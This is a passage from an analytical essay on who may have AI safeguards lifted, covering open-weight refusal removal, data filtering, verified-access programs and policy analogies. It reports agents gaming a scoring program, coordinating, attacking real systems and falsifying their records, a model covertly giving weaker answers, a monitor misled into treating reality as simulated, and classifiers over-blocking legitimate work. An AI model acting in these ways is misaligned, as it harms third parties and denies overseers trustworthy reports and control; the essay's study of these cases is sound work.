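| 1 in 1,000 users is malicious | $10 million |
| 1 in 100,000 users is malicious | $1 billion |
| Removal makes the difference for 10% of malicious users | $10 million |
| Removal makes the difference for 0.1% of malicious users | $1 billion |
| Each honest user gains $10 | $10 million |
| Each honest user gains $1,000 | $1 billion |

Changing any one of these numbers by a factor of ten changes the limit by a factor of ten. For example, if a provider checked who its users were and this cut the malicious share to 1 in 100,000, it could accept ten times as much harm per case. People who argue that the information is already available are claiming that *d* is very small, and it would have to be small enough to offset how large *H* might be.

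The average harm can be high even if nearly all misuse is harmless. Suppose that of every 1,000 malicious users whom the safeguard would have stopped, 999 cause no harm and one starts a pandemic that costs $1 trillion. The average is then $1 billion, ten times the limit in the original example. Ordinary fraud would rarely cause such large losses, so the same calculation might support removing a safeguard against it.

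Restricting removal to experts changes several of the numbers. Honest experts probably gain more than the average user, but malicious experts can do more harm when they succeed, so *H* also rises. Removal might be decisive in more of their attempts, because experts can make better use of the help, or in fewer, because they didn't need it. The studies don't settle which. An exemption for experts could still be worthwhile because of how much honest experts gain, but not on the grounds that skill makes the capability safe.

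Even if we knew the value of every gain and loss from removing a safeguard, the total wouldn't show whether removal was fair. If a million people each gain $100 and one town suffers $90 million of damage, there is a net gain of $10 million, but the people in the town didn't agree to the risk and may get none of the benefit.

A woodworker deciding whether to take off a blade guard doesn't need to do this calculation. The woodworker would get both the easier cut and any injury, so the harm is already part of the decision, and nobody has to estimate how many woodworkers are malicious. Some will judge badly, but they all have a strong reason to be careful. A malicious AI user doesn't have that reason, because the harm falls on somebody else and may be what the user wants.

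## Compare altering one saw with altering a model

A woodworker who takes off a blade guard changes one saw and can put the guard back on before the next cut. The saw also cuts nothing until somebody pushes wood into it. The blade-guard argument assumes that removal affects one machine and that the tool does not act by itself.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A provider that keeps a model's weights can undo a mistake. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI stopped distributing it, the model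 would be harder to find, but existing copies would still work.

Suppose a model does $1 million of harm a month and its developer notices after three months. Withdrawing a model that runs only on the developer's computers limits the harm to about $3 million. If copies of an open-weight model stay in use for three years, the harm reaches $36 million. People abandon old models for better ones, so the harm probably won't continue forever, but the developer can't decide when it ends.

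Saw makers can't fully undo their mistakes either, since many owners ignore recalls. But an owner can't copy a faulty saw, whereas anyone with the weights of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and then copy the altered model as easily as the original.

### Who makes and uses altered models

In May 2026, NPR reported that Hugging Face had over 6,000 models altered with one popular technique for removing refusals, up from about 600 in 2024. Removing refusals used to take deep expertise, but software now automates it. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports that people published about 89 newly altered models per month before Weidmann released Heretic in late 2025, and about 338 per month afterward.

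*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) counted 11,598 altered models with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in all. We can't tell from these figures how many people use the models, because a few very popular ones raise the average and one person or program may download the same model many times. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found that 20 providers accounted for nearly 86% of downloads.

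Some people have good reasons to use models without safeguards. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that these models help people do cybersecurity research and catch criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research center in Nebraska, said the police might use such a model to simulate a terrorist attack. Other people use them for pornography.

NPR also found that someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted AI to make scam calls got a recommendation for Heretic. Hunter worried less about the information altered models provide than about the encouragement, because some give cheerful responses to bomb-making plans, which could push an isolated person further.

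This evidence is anecdotal because altered models run on their users' own computers, where nobody else can see the conversations. For indirect evidence, 10a Labs examined 1,643 publicly posted applications that use altered models. It classified 411 (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. An AI model did the sorting and nobody checked its accuracy, so the percentage is only a rough guide. It also doesn't measure how often people use the applications.

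### Altering a model for oneself and publishing it

Someone who removes a model's safeguards and keeps the altered copy at home meets the condition that removal affects one machine. A novelist who does this to write murder scenes is much like a hobbyist with an unguarded saw. Nobody else's model changes, and the novelist can delete the altered copy and go back to the original. The owner of a private copy can still hurt other people by using it for fraud, but the law can then hold that owner responsible.

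But the novelist will probably remove more safeguards than the novel requires. Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models on requests for things like election disinformation, criminal instructions and ways around regulations. The altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average, compared with 19.2% for unaltered models. So a model altered for fiction may also help with crime.

Publishing the altered model is different, because the people who download it may lack both the publisher's skill and the publisher's good intentions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that a professional team can remove the safeguards and release a version that anyone can run, so users with few resources don't need to make the difficult changes themselves. Other people then spread it further. 10a Labs found 3,471 original altered models and 8,164 repackaged copies, about 2.4 for each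 original. Most of the people who repackaged models hadn't altered any themselves. One account that had published 936 of the copies later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that its models persist in other people's copies.

Hartford's argument that his computer should do what he wants supports altering a model for private use much better than it supports publishing one. Hartford also created Dolphin, a family of altered models that 10a Labs found in 30% of the applications it studied. He could reply that each person who downloads Dolphin chooses to run it on their own computer. That is true, so publishing an altered model is more like leaving an endless supply of unguarded saws by the roadside for anyone to take than like loosening the guard on every saw.

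Someone who publishes an altered model has two better defenses. The first is that it helps researchers and writers who can't alter a model themselves. The second is that one more altered copy adds little risk if hundreds already exist, but this doesn't apply to the first altered copy of a more capable model.

People can also weaken safeguards without meaning to. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, further training on ordinary, harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals, as if fitting a new blade occasionally loosened a saw's guard. A hospital that adapts a model to its own records might then share it without knowing that its safeguards are weaker.

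### Attempts to make safeguards last

Removing most safeguards takes far less work than building a new model, because developers add them after the model has learned what it is supposed to withhold. Publishing weights would be much safer if the two took equal work. Several groups have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text from which they had removed material about dual-use biology. The stricter of their two filters removed 8–9% of the documents. The resulting models did poorly on harmless test questions that stand in for knowledge of biological weapons, and did as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. When the researchers tried to teach them the missing subject, the filtered models resisted up to 300 million tokens (short pieces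 of text) of retraining, more than ten times as much as models whose safeguards were added later. But they could still use dangerous material if someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

More precise filtering seems to work better. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared removing individual tokens with removing whole documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. Removing tokens left their largest model only as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one thirtieth for removing documents. Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the most capable models are far larger than those tested.

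Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and repeatedly adjusted their models during training to make them worse at medicine. In a model with a billion parameters, undoing this took 20 times as much retraining as undoing filtering alone, but still only about 2.1 million tokens, roughly 0.01% as much text as the model's original training used.

Undoing a model's safeguards appears to cost little money. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that biologists use to study proteins. This made the models worse at predicting viral proteins and left their other abilities mostly intact, but about $80 of computing restored the lost performance even in the largest model. The same researchers estimate that undoing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*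 would cost less than $100.

That estimate assumes the attacker has suitable data and knows how to train a model. Those requirements may well stop a lone amateur, but once one skilled person meets them and publishes the altered model, the amateur can download it. So, unlike the guard on a beginner's saw, a safeguard that only experts can remove doesn't reliably stay in place for everyone else.

Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole technical fields, such as areas of biology, and poorly for general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to comply. Nobody knows whether it can separate skills as closely connected as attacking and defending a computer network. Results vary even within biology, and one test found filtering ineffective for OpenAI's GPT-OSS models. OpenAI reported, however, that deliberately retrained versions of those models stayed below its threshold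 for high risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still lists the real-world effectiveness of such measures as a key gap in the evidence.

Developers can at least delay the irreversible step of publishing a model's weights. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, let selected security partners test its successor GLM-5.3 first, then gave more people access through its own servers, and published the weights last. Z.AI could have stopped at any point before publishing them. It also helped write the framework that recommends this approach, so it isn't a neutral judge of how well it works.

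### Tools that act by themselves

An AI agent can pursue a task for hours without anyone watching, and in 2026 several agents broke into real organizations' computers during tests.

The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face in July. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents separate hacking exercises and meant to keep the agents apart. Some exercises were impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work, and one set up a message board that others discovered.

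About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they wanted to learn how the scoring worked more than they wanted to steal answers. Their written reasoning shows they knew the attack was outside their assignment. They joined because they expected it to help the group's efforts to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help other agents. Some also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. The falsifications METR found were small tests, and whenever agents explained why they were interested in altering records, their aim was to trick the scoring program, not people.

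METR's investigators had more than a thousand very long records to read and left much of the reading to AI programs that often made mistakes, so they may have missed things. They also didn't examine whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, describes four cases involving the company's own models. All four happened in security exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

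- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a name like that of its fictional target, copied user data and deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 put harmful software in a public collection that programmers download from, and 15 outside systems installed it.
- An internal research model broke into strangers' accounts but stopped when it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic reran parts of the exercise, the model usually carried on.
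- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

In July, Anthropic had said that the three cases it then knew about were closer to operational failures. It later concluded that the models had also behaved badly, explaining away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything, no cooperation between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic considers this kind of misbehavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic was judging its own products, but it has agreed to let METR investigate.

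Some safeguards are meant to restrain the model's own conduct, and the user's skill mostly doesn't matter for these. The companies running the tests had as much experience with AI models as anyone. But each of Anthropic's runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, and even an expert in network security may be asleep when an agent picks its next target.

Good instructions help. Anthropic's exercises hadn't specified which systems Claude could attack, and Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that it lacked permission. But in the penetration-testing experiment by Yu and colleagues, most users' agents went beyond limits the users had spelled out.

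One safeguard can also restrain both the user and the model. The testers had switched off the filters that normally stop people from using Claude for hacking, as is usual in such exercises. Anthropic found that the filters on another model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. So if a security expert gets such a filter lifted because they would never misuse the model, they also lose some protection against what the model might do by itself.

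### The fence around an industrial robot

A better physical comparison for these safeguards is the fence around an industrial robot. A robot arm in a car factory swings through its programmed movements whether or not anyone is in the way, so the factory puts a fence around it, often with a gate that stops the robot when opened. The fence protects everyone on the factory floor, so the programmer's expertise is no reason to take it down. Technicians sometimes have to work inside the fence, but they normally shut the robot off first or run it slowly with a stop control in hand. They need training, but these precautions also replace the fence's protection while they work.

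The comparison also fails in some ways. A robot arm has a fixed reach, so engineers know where to put the fence, whereas an agent with an internet connection can reach computers anywhere. A robot doesn't search for a gap in its fence, but OpenAI's agents found a way to communicate that their operators hadn't intended. A missing fence panel is easy to see, but Anthropic found its first three incidents only after reviewing 141,006 test runs, and it didn't discover the fourth, from January, until August.

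A robot can also do its whole job inside the fence, but many agents are useful because they work outside one, by sending email or buying things. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a separate test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions. Because the access was intentional, the model's own restraint mattered more.

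People who want fewer safeguards in the model can reply that a firm running agents can restrict those agents itself, by cutting off internet access, limiting which accounts they may use and stopping them when they do something unexpected. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, calls the Hugging Face attack more of "a containment story than an attacker story" and argues that long-established security practices still decide the outcome. Anthropic partly agrees, since it believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test systems had been properly isolated. Firms that run open-weight models on their own computers have to supply such controls anyway, because no provider monitors them.

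This is a good reply, but it works best when the isolation never fails. Suppose a firm's isolation fails in 1 of every 1,000 runs. In Anthropic's simulated version of one exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. At those rates, 10,000 runs would lead to about eight harmful actions with Mythos 5 and three with a newer model. Better isolation would reduce both numbers, but a model that never took such actions would cause none even when the isolation failed. Anthropic likewise says that Claude should behave well "when other layers fail."

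The layers can also fail together. Anthropic tested a new monitor that checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It found that the monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as simulated.

A firm with strong controls may still have a reasonable case for relaxing some of the model's own restraints, but that case depends on the controls, not the user's skill. A beginner at a company that isolates its agents well may put other people at less risk than an expert running an unrestrained agent on an internet-connected home computer.

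## Decide who may have a safeguard lifted

A user's skill is a poor predictor of the risk they pose to other people. A provider might therefore prefer to keep every safeguard on for everyone rather than judge individual users. Whether that is reasonable depends on how much legitimate work the safeguards block.

### What safeguards cost honest users

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with filters, called classifiers, that sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users were notified when this "fallback" happened, which was in less than 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

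The figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to catch, so it isn't an error rate. It is also an average across users with very different jobs. If 1 user in 20 were a biologist, and Fable rerouted all the biologists' sessions and nobody else's, the average would be 5% even though no biologist could use the model for work.

The safeguards did serve biologists badly. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, because refining the classifiers first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It later retrained them on more detailed rules, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable handed about 85% fewer biology questions to another model in the company's tests. Fable now answers many more questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. But as of that August update, it still handed off questions about virology, toxicology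 and molecular design, and Anthropic conceded that professional biologists couldn't yet use it for research.

Safeguards can also block people who don't work in a dangerous field. In August 2026 Mike Loukides, who compiles a monthly list of technology trends for the publisher O'Reilly, described a tool he had built with Claude to read about a dozen news sites each day and summarize the important articles. After a couple of months it stopped working, because Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards had flagged it as possible cybersecurity work.

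The phrase "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting" seems to have triggered the safeguard. Claude had written it in a description of one of the sites. Loukides changed the wording, but the old conversation stayed blocked and the tool ran only in a new one. Claude said this was because the safeguard judges whole conversations. A different Claude model ran the tool without trouble, and an OpenAI model ran a very similar one.

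Loukides accepts that some mistakes are unavoidable, since a filter that catches more dangerous requests will usually catch more harmless ones too. His stronger complaint is that users can't know where the limits are or when they will change. Claude Code refused to answer a writer at AppSec Santa (2026) who asked about a worm (software that spreads by itself) that targeted Claude Code. The refusal linked to an Anthropic program that relaxes the safeguards for verified security professionals.

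### Six ways to choose

*The same rules for everyone* require no information about users, so they don't reduce their privacy. They fail with dual-use requests, because rules strict enough to stop dishonest users also block honest ones.

A provider can instead let *the business that deploys the model* choose some settings. A medical publisher might want blunt answers about drug doses, and a homework site might want no violence in its stories. The provider knows that the business has accepted its terms, but it knows nothing about the user, who may not know which settings the business chose. This works well for a hospital that gives accounts only to its staff, but badly for a website where anyone can sign up.

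*An age check* proves at most that the user is an adult. That may be enough for erotica, but it doesn't screen out adults who want help with fraud. Users may have to submit an ID or a photo of their face, and a teenager can still borrow a parent's account.

*A declared profession* proves nothing, since any user can type one. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) points out that safety systems usually infer who is asking, and why, from the request itself, which makes the context easy to fake. A provider can still reasonably take people at their word when a lie would mainly hurt the liar, as when someone pretends to be a nurse to get a franker answer about their own medicine.

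*A verified identity* proves who the user is but not what they want. It is mainly useful after misuse, when the provider can ban the person and the police can find them. This deters people who fear getting caught, but not a foreign intelligence officer with a false passport. Requiring verification also excludes people without documents and gives criminals a reason to steal verified accounts.

*Vetting an organization and logging its use* gives the provider the most evidence. The provider can learn what the organization does and who is responsible for its users, and can check the logs for misuse. The organization spends time on vetting and gives up some confidentiality, and people without an employer may not qualify. This method fails if an employee is dishonest or nobody reads the logs.

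Every check also turns away honest people. If a million people applied and 100 were malicious, a check that stopped 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejected 5% of the rest would admit about 950,000 people, 10 of them malicious. That is nearly the tenfold cut in the malicious share from the earlier expected-harm example, but about 50,000 honest people would be denied access. The malicious share could also be higher among applicants than among ordinary users, because attackers would want to join a program that lifts safeguards.

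### Verified access for security work

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with an automated identity check. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reports that OpenAI then added tiers for people who could give further evidence that they were legitimate defenders. Individuals must have a government ID and pass a know-your-customer check like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

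They also need a physical security key, so that a stolen password isn't enough to get in. OpenAI gave existing individual members until October 1 to comply. The account security that comes with the key can also slow members down. OpenAI disables passwords and email recovery, ends sessions sooner, and makes people who use a recovery key wait 48 hours to get back in, which is a long time for somebody responding to an attack.

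In return, members get help with defensive work. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that promotes such keys, says this includes confirming reported weaknesses, analyzing malicious software, writing rules to detect attacks and checking that fixes work. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reports that in August OpenAI split its wider security project, Daybreak, into "Blue" and "Red" tiers.

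OpenAI's newest security model, released in November, is harder to get. Only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* reports that the company trained the model to find exploitable weaknesses while staying within the scope that researchers set, and still blocks some high-risk activity. OpenAI doesn't expect its vetting to prevent all misuse, according to *Trusted Access for Cyber の申請*, its Japanese application form for businesses.

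Anthropic started with organizations. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, to about 50 participants in Project Glasswing. The program expanded in June, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) reports that the new participants included power, water and healthcare companies. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says the program was meant to give defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers got similar models. When Anthropic announced the June expansion, it said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either.

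A week later the company decided its new safeguards were strong enough and released Fable 5 to everyone. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic was in effect selling the public a saw with the guard bolted on, and selling customers it had checked the same saw without the guard.

In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access to its most capable models. Anyone can still use the ordinary models to review code and fix known problems, but those models block most other security work. The table follows the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of December.

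| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it allows | Responding to attacks, analyzing malicious software, confirming weaknesses | Authorized break-in tests, developing exploits | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
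| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a photo ID, describes the work, and may have to take a live selfie. An organization that wants Red Team Access must run background checks, control its staff's devices, and restrict outgoing network connections.

A company with its own testing team can submit its testers' professional certificates, published research, or an old test report. Whichever it submits, it must also confirm that somebody with authority over each system approves the test in advance. The testers' skill counts for something, but the certificates seem to matter mostly as evidence that the testers are who they say they are, since an impostor would find them hard to get.

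No tier permits mass destruction of data, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion, election interference or any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic's safeguards in other fields, such as biology, also stay on. A classifier may still wrongly block approved users from doing permitted work.

According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may refuse an organization if it can't verify what the organization does, or if a government might force the organization to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. It normally keeps members' data to check for misuse, although some organizations are exempt.

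### Verified access for biology

The biology programs mostly deal with institutions. OpenAI asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and to describe a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. A vaccine institute that wants to study viruses would fit, while a furniture company would have to explain why it needs access. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers a less restricted service to selected institutions after a review that covers their biosafety and security. OpenAI acknowledges there that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers.

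A provider can lift a safeguard in one field and keep the others in place. In June, Anthropic planned to give a few researchers Fable with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed but the cybersecurity safeguards still on. By August, working with the US government, it had enrolled its first participants. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, whose safeguards are more permissive for biology.

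### Matching users to subjects

Wybitul proposes a general version of these programs. A system would sort the model's answer into a risk category, such as advanced virology, and check whether the user holds the credential for it, rather than deciding only whether the request looks harmful. If the user doesn't, the system would block the answer and explain which credential is needed. It would still refuse clearly harmful requests from everyone.

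Wybitul's scheme is meant to stop an attacker who splits a forbidden question into many innocent-looking ones. A filter that checks each question separately may let them all through, because students ask the same things. Under the scheme, the questions would all count as advanced virology, so an unverified attacker would get no answers.

Wybitul suggests starting with only two levels. Most subjects would need no credential. For advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, an authorized representative of the user's institution would have to confirm the user's affiliation. In borderline cases the model would answer, but the system would keep a more detailed log.

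The paper also proposes a new way to recognize the category. Developers would train a small module inside the model on a single subject, such as virology, along with a gate that turns the module on when the model needs that knowledge. An outside program would monitor the gate and check the user's credentials whenever the gate turned the module on. Ordinary filters are often weaker than the model they monitor, so they can miss a clever request, but this detector would be part of the model. The idea is theoretical, and Wybitul says researchers still have to test whether it works in large models.

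Wybitul admits that the scheme raises problems of privacy, unequal access and false alarms. A patient reading up on a rare infection may ask the same advanced questions as a virologist but have no institution to vouch for them. Nobody can enforce the scheme on people who run an open-weight model at home.

A deeper weakness is that the credential is tied to a person and a subject but doesn't establish what the person intends to do. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an army biodefense laboratory, mailed the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. Ivins died before any trial, and a scientific panel later questioned how much the genetic evidence could prove. But if the FBI was right, the attacker would have passed any check on identity, affiliation or skill. Access controls can make such people rarer among users and easier to trace, which would ease the dual-use dilemma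 but not "solve" it.

### Should one company decide?

All these programs leave the decision largely to the provider. A dispute over Fable showed why that worries people. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), critics found in the model's 319-page safety document, or system card, that Fable would deliberately give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development without telling the user. These included requests about building the infrastructure for training large models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

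Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in this underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's project to build an AI scientist, thought concentrating these capabilities would slow science.

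Anthropic apologized within days and made the limits visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes its explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for gaps, so making one robust takes time, while a hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic now called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would go openly to Opus 4.8, as flagged cybersecurity and biology requests already did. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop these restrictions entirely. A US export-control order then took Fable offline on June 12.

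Hiding the limits was hard to defend, because a user who unknowingly gets a weakened answer may build on it instead of trying another model, as they could after a refusal. Disclosing the limits would still leave open whether Anthropic should restrict this work at all. The company argued that the limits avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its rules. If those developers' models would be dangerous, the restriction protects third parties. It also protects Anthropic from competition, and outsiders can't easily tell which reason matters more to the company.

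The same worry applies to verified access. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw a member's access at its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies, so a security firm that depends on the model could suddenly lose business. Programs that favor established organizations also give some support to Weidmann's fear of entrenched power.

Providers can answer that customers may go elsewhere, as Loukides could when an OpenAI model ran a similar tool. That answer is good for a news digest but weaker for the most capable models, because few companies make them and those companies restrict much the same things. Anthropic publishes its criteria and review targets, and a rejected applicant can reapply after seven days. A right of appeal to someone outside the company would protect applicants more.

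### What licenses require besides skill

Governments already restrict who may handle some dangerous things, and they generally don't leave that choice to the manufacturer. In the United States, only certified applicators, or people working under them, may use the most hazardous pesticides. Commercial applicators must pass an exam to show their skill, but they must also keep records, renew their certification and follow the product's label, even if they think the permitted dose is too cautious.

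The rules for explosives are an even clearer example of permission based on accountability. Federal permit holders must pass a background check, store their explosives securely, keep records and report any theft within 24 hours. The federal government doesn't test whether applicants can blast rock safely, though many states do.

A doctor needs years of training to get a license, and even then may prescribe opioids only for a legitimate medical purpose. Records help investigators find doctors who break this rule. Patients don't need any skill, because a doctor and a pharmacist control access to the drug. Similarly, Anthropic's program lets security firms with separate approval use the less restricted model in their work for clients. The firm's staff may give the client a finished report, but the client never prompts the model.

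These systems also fail. Licensed doctors and pharmacies supplied many of the pills in the American opioid epidemic, and the records did little good while nobody acted on them. An AI provider can keep much fuller records than a pharmacy does by storing every question and answer, but users then lose more privacy.

Providers use contracts to create some of this accountability. The Trusted Access for Cyber terms require the customer to cover OpenAI's costs if somebody uses the access in breach of the terms and a third party has to be paid. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply, though some government bodies are exempt. This gives a large company a good reason to supervise its staff. It does less to deter an individual who couldn't pay for a hospital's ruined network, and it protects OpenAI more directly than the hospital.

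### Two applicants

Suppose a hospital toxicologist asks a model for help because a patient has swallowed an unknown insecticide. The provider should let anyone get information about symptoms and antidotes without checking credentials, because it could save the patient and would be of little use to a poisoner. If a classifier wrongly flags the question because it mentions a poison, falling back to a slightly weaker model is much better than refusing.

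The toxicologist's research is different because a detailed question about how a family of toxins damages nerves could help in designing either a treatment or a weapon. The hospital should apply in advance, confirm the purpose and give access only to the toxicology team. The provider should log the requests, the team should leave out patients' names, and each person's access should end when they leave the job. Anthropic's cybersecurity program wouldn't help, because it doesn't change the biology safeguards.

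If the toxicologist asks how to make a nerve agent, or how to make a poison harder to detect, the provider should refuse. A doctor can treat poisoning without this knowledge, and a medical degree doesn't prove good intentions.

Some independent security researchers look for flaws in widely used software and report them for a reward. They have no employer to vouch for them, but they can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access with an ID and a description of their work. This access covers analyzing malicious software and confirming that a flaw is real, which may be most of what they need.

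Developing exploits or breaking into clients' networks requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. The researcher could register a business and apply as a testing firm. A small firm without an industry credential can meet the evidence requirement by being at least a year old and having two certified testers, but a person working alone wouldn't have the second tester. A recent credit in the firm's name for finding a publicly cataloged flaw would also meet the requirement, though it wouldn't guarantee approval.

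The rule favoring firms is understandable, because a firm can supervise its staff and has more to lose than an individual. But it may exclude someone who has responsibly reported software flaws for ten years while admitting a new employee at a large company. A fairer rule would let individuals with such a record develop exploits on computers cut off from the internet, for software whose owner invites testing. The provider should require regular renewal of the permission and keep blocking attacks on anything else, because an AI agent might go beyond the agreed targets even if the researcher would not.

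## Judge the analogy in policy disputes

Legislatures and defense departments make decisions about AI that affect whole industries, and people who want to influence those decisions often compare AI with something more familiar, such as a word processor, a plane or a bomb.

### How comparisons influence policy

Many US states have set up committees to study AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the 18 reports these committees had published. The committees often struggled to define AI and compared it with older technologies instead. The Illinois committee chose "electricity and the internal combustion engine", and the Massachusetts committee chose the space race.

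The researchers suggest each comparison could lead to different laws. Legislators who think of AI as another internet may look to open standards, consumer rights and data protection, while those who think of it as a space race may look to research funding and the military. The study doesn't show that this has happened, because it covered the committees' reports but not the laws that followed, and the researchers didn't interview any officials.

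None of the reports discussed the risk that an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with people's, although 48% of the research papers in the comparison did. Someone who thinks of AI as a kind of electricity wouldn't expect that risk. But the committees may have had other reasons to leave it out, such as finding it far-fetched.

In the 2023 literature review *AI Is Like…*, legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including the invention of fire and first contact with aliens. He argued that analogies affect policy long before anyone drafts a law, because they influence which problems researchers study and which ones politicians hear about.

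*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that policymakers should stop treating advanced AI as a tool, product or platform, a habit it calls the "analogy trap". It proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, states and companies, because AI systems already screen job applicants and decide on loans with little human involvement. The paper concedes that policymakers often reason from analogies successfully. Its own proposal is also partly an analogy, since it compares AI systems with states and companies, and needs testing as much as the tool comparison does. Calling a model an actor doesn't settle who may remove its safeguards either.

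### Five questions for a policy comparison

Policy disputes involve more people than a dispute between a provider and a user, and the person who wants a safeguard lifted may not be the one who will use the tool. These questions apply to any comparison between AI and a physical tool:

1. Which safeguard is at issue?
2. Whom does it protect?
3. Who wants it lifted, and on what grounds?
4. How far would lifting it reach?
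5. What would replace it?

Each question has a clear answer in OSHA's rule for cutting dadoes, and none of the answers depends on the operator's skill. The safeguard is the hood over the blade, which protects the operator and anyone standing nearby. The employer wants it off because it blocks the cut. The employer removes it from one saw for one job and replaces it with jigs or featherboards that hold the wood.

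### Should the law regulate models or their uses?

In 2024 California's legislature debated SB 1047, a bill about the risks of the largest AI models. Its final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test these models, write a safety plan, be able to shut down the copies they controlled, and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass deaths or damage of at least $500 million.

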